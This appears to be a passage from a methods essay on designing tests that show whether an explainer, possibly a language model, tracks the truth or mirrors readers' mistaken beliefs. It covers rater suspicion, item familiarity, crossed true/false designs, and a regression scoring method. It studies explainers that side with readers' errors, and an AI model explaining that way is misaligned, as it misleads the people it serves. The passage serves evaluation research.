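This comparison needs many raters because each gives only one first answer. If 200 raters start with a random item from a balanced set, about 100 will start with a misconception item. If 90 percent of those 100 accept the popular claim, the margin of error is about six percentage points. A researcher could then detect a fall to 75 percent later in the test, but not a fall to 88 percent.

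The order of the items must vary between raters. In a study of 1,002 people in India, discrimination improved by 0.45 standard deviations after they played the Bad News Game, but everyone rated one set of headlines before playing and another set afterwards, and the second set may have been easier.

Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the study with 150 people of Indian nationality and swapped the order of the two headline sets for about half of them. Overall, neither discrimination nor bias changed significantly. Among participants who saw the headlines in the original order, discrimination didn't improve, but answers shifted significantly toward "false". If the researchers had used only that order, they might have attributed the shift to the game when the headlines could have caused it.

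Even with a random order, a change during the test isn't always due to suspicion. Tired raters may start to guess, which moves acceptance toward 50 percent on both kinds of item. Raters may also learn from the explanations, especially if several items concern the same subject. If the study's title made raters suspicious before they started, their answers will change little during the test.

A researcher testing a language model can present the same items in a fresh conversation and at the end of a long one, then compare the answers. Any difference comes from the earlier conversation, but it could reflect suspicion or the model's difficulty with long texts.

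### Warning some raters on purpose

A pilot can also show how suspicion affects answers to a particular set of items. The researcher warns a randomly chosen group of raters that most people get some of the questions wrong. Suppose that, on both kinds of item, the unwarned raters accept 90 percent of the popular claims and the warned raters accept 70 percent. The unwarned raters can't have been fully suspicious already, and a suspicious group would accept roughly 20 percentage points fewer of the claims.

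If the warned raters instead reject many misconceptions but few ordinary claims, they may be recognizing the misconceptions from some feature of the items. The warning could also have made them think harder, or search their memories for corrections they had forgotten. Twins can help distinguish these explanations.

A result in which the warning makes no difference is harder to interpret. The unwarned raters may have been as suspicious as the warned ones, or the warned raters may have ignored the warning. The baseline survey can settle this if it shows that similar people normally accept far more of the claims than these raters did. The warned group is also only a rough guide to natural suspicion, because a rater who notices a trick herself may trust that discovery more than an instruction.

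### Asking raters what other people would say

Suspicious raters may still know what they would have answered if they hadn't been suspicious. To estimate this unprompted belief, the researcher can ask raters to predict what most people would say if nobody had warned them about tricks. A suspicious rater predicts the popular answer and gives the opposite one both on misconception items and on items where the popular answer is correct, while a knowledgeable rater does this only on the misconception items.

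In his experiment with lines and shapes, Koriat asked participants, after the warning, to predict how unwarned people would answer. The predicted answers were right for 74 percent of the ordinary pairs and 21 percent of the misleading ones. Unwarned people in the earlier study had been right on 82 and 25 percent, so the predictions were fairly close. Participants only had to report which answer looked right at first, so they didn't need to know which pairs were misleading.

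However, the diagnosis can depend on whether the researcher uses the predictions or the earlier study as a baseline. The participants' own answers suggest mild suspicion when compared with the earlier study, but not when compared with their predictions, because they were right on the ordinary pairs slightly more often (76 percent) than they predicted others would be (74 percent). The warning may have influenced those predictions too, since the same participants had predicted 79 percent before it. With only 20 participants, these small differences could also be due to chance.

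Raters may predict other people's answers less accurately for popular myths than for lines and shapes. A rater who has known for years that learning styles are a myth may overestimate how many other people know it. Asking what "most people" would say also suggests that most people are wrong, so this question should come after raters have given all of their own answers.

### Asking about the study afterwards

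The most direct check is to ask raters what they thought the study was about. Speckmann and Unkelbach asked participants at the end of their study whether they had any suspicions about its aim. An open question, such as "What do you think we were trying to find out?", is the best start because it doesn't suggest an answer. The researcher can then ask whether any questions seemed like tricks, which ones, and when the rater first thought so.

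The answers are most useful alongside the ratings. If raters who reported suspicion accepted fewer popular claims of both kinds than other raters did, their suspicion probably affected their ratings. If they accepted just as many, they may have suspected a trick without acting on it, or thought of it only when the researcher asked.

Asking raters whether they suspected trick questions can make them think they did. A rater who never thought about tricks may remember some surprising explanations and decide that she must have been suspicious all along. Another may hide her suspicion for fear of losing her payment. Removing everyone who reports suspicion can therefore exclude unsuspecting raters and keep suspicious ones.

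Questions asked before or during the test are riskier because they can change the ratings. Clayton and colleagues recognized a similar risk in their own study, where participants judged the accuracy of real and made-up political statements before seeing the headlines, which might have made them look for deception. The researchers separated the two tasks with political knowledge questions, and they point out that the labels had also lowered belief in earlier studies that didn't include the judgment task. In a pilot, the researcher can measure the risk by questioning a random half of the raters early and comparing their later ratings with those of the other half.

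### From pattern to diagnosis

The table compares answers in the test with a baseline survey of similar people who had no reason to expect tricks.

| Pattern | Likely diagnosis | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of popular claims matches the baseline on both kinds of item | Unsuspecting raters | The baseline group was suspicious too |
| Acceptance is lower on both kinds of item | Blanket suspicion | Guessing or carelessness |
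| Acceptance is lower only on misconception items, and raters also reject the twins | Selective recognition | Confusing twins |
| Acceptance is lower only on misconception items, and raters accept the twins | Knowledge | Raters remember the answers but notice the edits |
| Acceptance falls on both kinds of item as the test goes on | Suspicion learned during the test | Tiredness |

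## How can a test be built to withstand suspicion and familiarity?

A researcher who discovers only afterwards that raters were suspicious may have to discard their ratings. It is less wasteful to plan the items, presentation and scoring so that suspicion and familiarity have little effect on the results. Each choice has a drawback, and some that work well against suspicion do nothing about familiarity.

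### Crossing how a claim sounds with whether it is true

To keep raters from scoring well by rejecting every claim, a researcher can vary whether a claim sounds right independently of whether it is right. The examples below come from *Ghosts of Theories Past* (Shtulman and Valcarcel, 2011), a study of whether people keep their childhood ideas about nature after learning the science.

| | True | False |
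|---|---|---|
| Sounds true | Rocks are composed of matter | Fire is composed of matter |
| Sounds false | Air is composed of matter | Numbers are composed of matter |

If most people go by how a claim sounds, the statements about fire and air are misconception items, and those about rocks and numbers are ordinary items. A rater who always answers "false" gets half of each kind right, as does one who always answers "true". This balance guards against blanket suspicion, as in the earlier model. The four statements differ only in their subject, so a rater can't tell from the phrasing which ones are misleading.

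Shtulman and Valcarcel wrote 200 statements of this kind, covering five concepts in each of ten fields, such as astronomy, evolution and fractions. They asked 65 undergraduates to judge each one as quickly as possible without sacrificing accuracy. The students were right on 84 percent of the statements where intuition agrees with science and 63 percent of those where it doesn't. They averaged 3.3 seconds on the first kind and 3.8 on the second.

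The best-known version of the study, published in 2012, tested 150 students and again used 200 statements. Scientific American's *Your Scientific Reasoning Is More Flawed Than You Think* reports that the students took almost half a second longer on statements that conflict with intuition. *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan* (Shtulman and Harrington, 2016) reports that the conflict showed up in 86 percent of the 50 concepts.

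These statements would need more screening before use in a test of explanations. The students in the first study got 63 percent of the counterintuitive statements right, so the typical one is not a misconception item. They got more than half wrong only in evolution, and they would probably have got more right if they hadn't been hurrying. Adolescents did only slightly worse in *Inhibitory control and counterintuitive science and maths reasoning in adolescence*, with 55 percent right on misconception trials and 82 percent on control trials.

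Surprising truths are probably harder to find than appealing falsehoods. The younger adults in Shtulman and Harrington's study accepted 81 percent of the true statements but rejected only 69 percent of the false ones. If people lean towards answering "true", fewer of them will reject a true claim just because it sounds wrong.

The two kinds of item should also match in length and style. *An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics* paired 128 statements by concept, made half of them true, and used 566 words in total for the intuitive statements and 568 for the counterintuitive ones. Matching items in advance avoids having to remove some later because of their wording. But it is easier with statements about matter than with popular myths. Replacing "fire" with "air" produces a surprising truth, but no single-word change does this for the learning-styles myth.

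### Finding items that raters and models haven't seen

Crossing the items doesn't help with raters who have seen the myths before. The easiest response is to rewrite public items, but language models may still recognize a lightly edited version, as they seem to have done in the tests by Malek and colleagues. Rewriting can also change the right answer, so someone has to verify each item again, as Namjoo and colleagues point out. A person who knows that learning styles are a myth will also recognize the idea in any wording.

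New questions avoid the problem of familiarity if they concern errors that nobody has publicized. Writing correct questions is now fairly easy. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* used language models to write questions from textbooks. Experts checked a random sample, spending about 24 minutes on each problem, and found errors in 3 percent of the machine learning answers and none of the finance answers. Because the process is automatic, researchers can generate a new set when an old one leaks. But a new question is useful in a misconception-based test only if most people give the same wrong answer to it.

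### Why new shared errors are hard to find

An error that many people share tends to attract attention, and someone eventually writes an article correcting it. Researchers therefore have to look for common errors that are not yet widely known to be errors.

One method is to ask the public many questions and keep the ones people often get wrong. Gapminder, a Swedish educational foundation, does this with facts about global trends. It says it has put thousands of questions to people in many countries, and its *Facts* page reports hundreds of misconceptions. In a 2017 survey of fourteen rich countries, Gapminder asked 12 questions with three options each. People averaged 2.2 correct answers, while guessing would have averaged 4. Ignorance alone can't explain a score below chance, so many people must have shared mistaken ideas.

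Even so, some of these questions may not be misconception items. The average person answered 82 percent of them wrong, but each question had two wrong options, so the more popular one may have drawn as few as 41 percent of people on average, which is less than a majority.

Screening also produces false discoveries. Suppose a researcher asks 30 people each of 100 yes-or-no questions, and every question misleads exactly half of the public. By chance, about 18 of the questions will seem to mislead at least 60 percent. The researcher should therefore measure belief again in a new sample before calling any question a misconception item.

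Another method is to look for errors in people's own work. In *McMining* (2025), the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched 339 sets of programs for misunderstandings of how the programming language works. It found 41 that were not on the researchers' list and that a language model judged to be genuine. Models also mistook code that was merely inefficient for a sign of misunderstanding. Similar searches of exam answers or online discussions could suggest new myths, though a survey would still be needed to measure how many people believe them.

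Publishing good test items shortens their useful life. Gapminder's *The Worldview Upgrader* (2020) teaches people the facts behind questions chosen because most people get them wrong, but this also makes the questions familiar. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *Counterintuitive Problems in Discrete Probability*, reworded well-known problems so that language models wouldn't recognize them, then published all 20 problems with solutions. Other researchers can now check the work, but future models may learn the answers.

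Keeping a set private reverses this trade-off. It also protects the questions only temporarily, because raters can copy them and a company that hosts a model receives every question researchers send it. A reasonable compromise is to publish a few sample items, the measured belief rates and the procedure, and keep the other items private for later tests.

### Inventing the belief or leaving the truth to chance

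A researcher who wants to test only the explainer can invent the reader's belief instead of searching for shared errors. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) uses a language model to explain the correct answer to a science question, pick a wrong answer, and write a plausible misconception that leads to it. The model also invents a person who might hold that misconception. This method works with almost any question and lets the researcher vary belief and truth independently. But it tests only how an explainer responds to beliefs it is told about, and provides little evidence about what real audiences reward.

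For real audiences, the researcher can combine a predictable error in reasoning with a truth that depends on chance. The researcher could adapt one of Avena and colleagues' problems. A basket holds 54 red apples and 6 green ones. A blindfolded man who can tell the colors apart by touch with 85 percent accuracy picks an apple at random and says that it is green. The chance that it is green is only 17 in 44, or 39 percent, because there are so many red apples he could misjudge, but it is tempting to conclude that the apple is probably green.

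If the basket instead holds 30 apples of each color, the chance is 85 percent and the tempting answer is right. The researcher can toss a coin to decide which basket each rater gets. A rater who remembers that such puzzles have surprising answers, and so always says "probably red," will be right only half the time. Published corrections can't help her, because the answer depends on the numbers. Asking whether the apple is probably *red* reverses the tempting answer and provides the other two kinds of statement in the crossed design.

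Some raters will calculate the answer to these puzzles, so the researcher still has to measure how many fall for the tempting one. The puzzles also test explanations of a calculation, while a developer may care more about explanations of health or history.

Unpublished results offer more variety. Suppose a team has finished an experiment on memory and the result contradicts what most people predict. Until the team publishes it, nobody can have read a correction. But the explainer can't have learned the result either, so the researcher has to give it the data. The test then shows whether the explainer reports evidence it has been given, and it may treat facts learned in training differently. A surprising result is also more likely than an expected one to be a fluke, so the team should repeat the experiment before using the result in a test.

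### Presenting the items

| Choice | Protects against | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral instructions | Raters learning in advance that popular answers are wrong | The researcher has to explain the purpose afterwards and correct any false explanations |
| Few misconception items per rater | Suspicion that grows during the session | More raters |
| No feedback until the end | Raters learning which kinds of question have surprising answers | Raters can't see how much of an accuracy bonus they have earned |
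| Ordinary questions around the misconception items | A noticeable run of surprises | A longer session |
| Four answer options | Suspicious raters reaching the truth by elimination | More false explanations to write |

Neutral instructions might say only that the study is about how people judge explanations. The title, recruitment notice and pictures need to be neutral too. In *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, Shtulman and Young (2024) showed some students scientific images, such as force diagrams, between true-or-false statements about life and matter. These students' odds of answering correctly were 57 percent higher than those of students who saw no images. The diagrams probably reminded them to use the scientific meaning of words such as "weight". Scientific images in an explanation test could therefore change the beliefs the test is supposed to measure.

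Raters can learn from the explanations themselves, even without feedback. In a second experiment, Shtulman and Young gave 138 students a seven-minute tutorial on either life or matter. Before the tutorial, the students were 10 percentage points less accurate on counterintuitive statements than on intuitive ones. Afterwards, the gap was 4 points in the subject they had studied, even though the statements were about new examples. The gap in the other subject didn't shrink in this way. A rater who has read a good explanation of why air is matter may no longer hold the misconception that fire is matter. Each rater should therefore see only one item on any subject.

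To keep the advantage of four answer options, the researcher needs an explanation for each one, including wrong answers that few people believe. Avena and colleagues mostly preferred open questions for language models, which contain no options to exploit, but they recommend multiple choice for studies of human reasoning. Open questions would also reveal people's unprompted beliefs, though someone would have to sort the replies.

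### Scoring explanations against measured belief

Even well-chosen items don't mislead everyone, so the researcher should ask raters for their own answers before they read an explanation. Abendroth and Richter (2026) did something similar in *More than true or false*, a study of how people judge claims about controversial subjects. They first asked 73 German students for their positions on 14 issues, such as biofuels and cannabis legalization. The students then judged four claims on each issue, one true and one false for each side.

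This design works even when nearly everyone agrees. On climate change, 67 of the 73 students took one position and 3 took the other. If the test had included only one claim on the subject, belief would hardly have varied. But each side had a true and a false claim, so every student with a position still saw a true and a false claim that supported it and another pair that opposed it.

To apply the idea to explanations, let s be +1 if an explanation supports a claim and −1 if it opposes it. Let t be +1 if the claim is true and −1 if it is false, and let b be +1 if the reader accepted the claim beforehand and −1 if she rejected it. The researcher then fits a linear regression, which finds the numbers that best predict s from t and b:

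s = β₀ + β_T × t + β_B × b + error

- The constant β₀ is the explainer's general leaning. It is positive if the explainer tends to support claims regardless of truth and belief.
- The truth coefficient β_T measures how far the explanation follows the facts when the reader's belief stays the same. A value of 0.6 means that the explainer is 60 percentage points more likely to support a true claim than a false one.
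- The belief coefficient β_B measures how far the explanation follows the reader when the truth stays the same, on the same scale.

An explainer that perfectly tracks the truth has a truth coefficient of 1 and a belief coefficient of 0, and these values are reversed for one that perfectly mirrors the reader's beliefs. If an explainer matches the reader's belief in 60 percent of the cases where belief and truth differ, and matches the truth in the other 40 percent, its truth coefficient is 0.4 and its belief coefficient is 0.6.

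The same equation can describe people if s stands for their own judgment or the explanation they choose. The next table gives the share of claims that Abendroth and Richter's students judged true.

| | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the student's position | 86% | 56% |
| Oppose the student's position | 58% | 37% |

Students accepted true claims more often than false ones, by 30 percentage points when the claims fit their position and 21 points when the claims opposed it, which averages to a truth coefficient of about 0.26. They also accepted claims that fit their position more often than claims that opposed it, by 28 points when the claims were true and 19 points when they were false, which averages to a belief coefficient of about 0.24. The facts and the students' own positions therefore influenced them about equally. Abendroth and Richter used a more elaborate model that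 also tests whether the effect of truth depends on belief.

The regression can't separate the effects of truth and belief if the two always match or always differ. On a set of false claims that every reader accepts, an explainer that agrees with readers behaves exactly like one that deliberately argues for falsehoods. The explainer is more likely to be agreeing with readers, but the researcher can't confirm this without including both claims that readers judge correctly and claims that they get wrong.

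### Does asking first arouse suspicion?

A rater who has just said that learning styles work, and then receives an explanation of the same subject, may wonder whether the question was a trick. She may also defend her answer because she has committed to it.

Suspicion that arises before a rater answers the question does little harm to the regression, because her answer already reflects it. If the question makes her suspicious only after she has answered, her recorded belief is out of date by the time she rates the explanation. This matters most when the researcher wants to know which explanations raters reward. It matters less when the researcher is classifying an explainer that receives the recorded answer, because the researcher knows exactly what the explainer was told.

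The usual alternative is to measure belief in a separate sample of similar people who never see an explanation. Abendroth and Richter combined the two approaches. They had 55 other students rate the claims before the main experiment, and dropped the Bermuda Triangle as a topic because 60 percent of those students had no clear position on it.

A separate sample gives only the average belief about each item. If 90 percent of people in the sample accept a claim and 10 percent reject it, the average on a scale from −1 to +1 is 0.8, and the researcher can use that figure as b for every rater. But the figure stays the same even if the raters become suspicious and their own beliefs shift. The safest design measures belief in both groups, in the separate sample without any hint of a trick and in the raters during the test.

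### A complete invented study

Suppose a researcher wants to compare two explainers and chooses 40 claims, ten of each kind in the crossed design. On every item, 90 percent of people give the popular answer, which is wrong on the 20 strong misconception items and right on the 20 ordinary ones. In the questionnaires that Griggs and Ransdell reviewed, about a quarter of the items qualified as misconceptions. At that rate, the researcher would need about 80 candidates to find the 20 misconception items. An expert would then need 16 hours to check the final 40 items, at 24 minutes each.

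The study then runs as follows:

1. A separate sample of 400 people answers eight questions each: one of each kind from the set, plus four other ordinary questions that don't count towards the results. Each of the 40 items gets 40 answers, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points.
2. The researcher recruits 800 raters and randomly assigns half to each explainer. Each rater gets the same mixture of eight questions, with no feedback and no two on the same subject.
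3. The rater answers a question. The explainer receives her answer and writes an explanation for her.
4. Someone who doesn't know her answer records which side the explanation takes.
5. The researcher fits the regression twice, once with the raters' own answers as b and once with the separate sample's averages.

Only two of each rater's eight questions are misconception items, so strong suspicion is unlikely. As a stress test, suppose that raters reverse their answers anyway, at the rates used earlier. Under blanket suspicion, they reverse 90 percent of their answers on both kinds of item. Under selective recognition, they reverse 90 percent on misconception items but 10 percent on ordinary ones.

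The next table shows the results for a perfect mirroring explainer. Each pair of coefficients gives truth first and belief second.

| Raters | Supports truth on misconception items | Supports truth on ordinary items | Coefficients from raters' own answers | Coefficients from separate sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuspecting | 10% | 90% | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Blanket suspicion | 82% | 18% | 0 and 1 | 0 and −0.8 |
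| Selective recognition | 82% | 82% | 0 and 1 | 0.64 and 0 |

A perfect truth-tracking explainer supports the truth on every item in all three cases, and its coefficients are always 1 and 0.

A researcher who used only the separate sample would still detect the mirroring explainer under blanket suspicion. Its belief coefficient would be negative, because it argues against what people normally believe, and its truth coefficient would be 0. But under selective recognition, the same analysis would make the explainer look mostly truthful. By using the raters' own answers, the researcher would detect it in both cases.

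Selective recognition still makes the study less precise. Each explainer writes 1,600 explanations that count, but only those written for readers who are wrong can be used to distinguish mirroring from truth-tracking. There are about 800 of these with unsuspecting raters or blanket suspicion, but only 288 with selective recognition. For an explainer that sides with the reader in 60 percent of such cases, the margin of error grows from about 3 percentage points to about 6. The real margins would be somewhat wider, because each rater and each item contributes several explanations.

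This analysis can miss one kind of mirroring. An explainer might ignore the individual reader's answer and support whatever most of the raters expect, perhaps because it was trained on their ratings. Under selective recognition, most raters expect the truth on all 40 items, so this explainer supports the truth every time, even for readers who are wrong. It gets coefficients of 1 and 0, just as a truth-tracking explainer does, and no analysis of these items can distinguish the two explainers.

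Adding puzzles like the one about the apples would help. Raters who recognize the type of puzzle may reverse the tempting answer, but unless they do the calculation, they will do so equally often for both baskets. An explainer that follows the majority would then argue against the tempting answer even when it is right.
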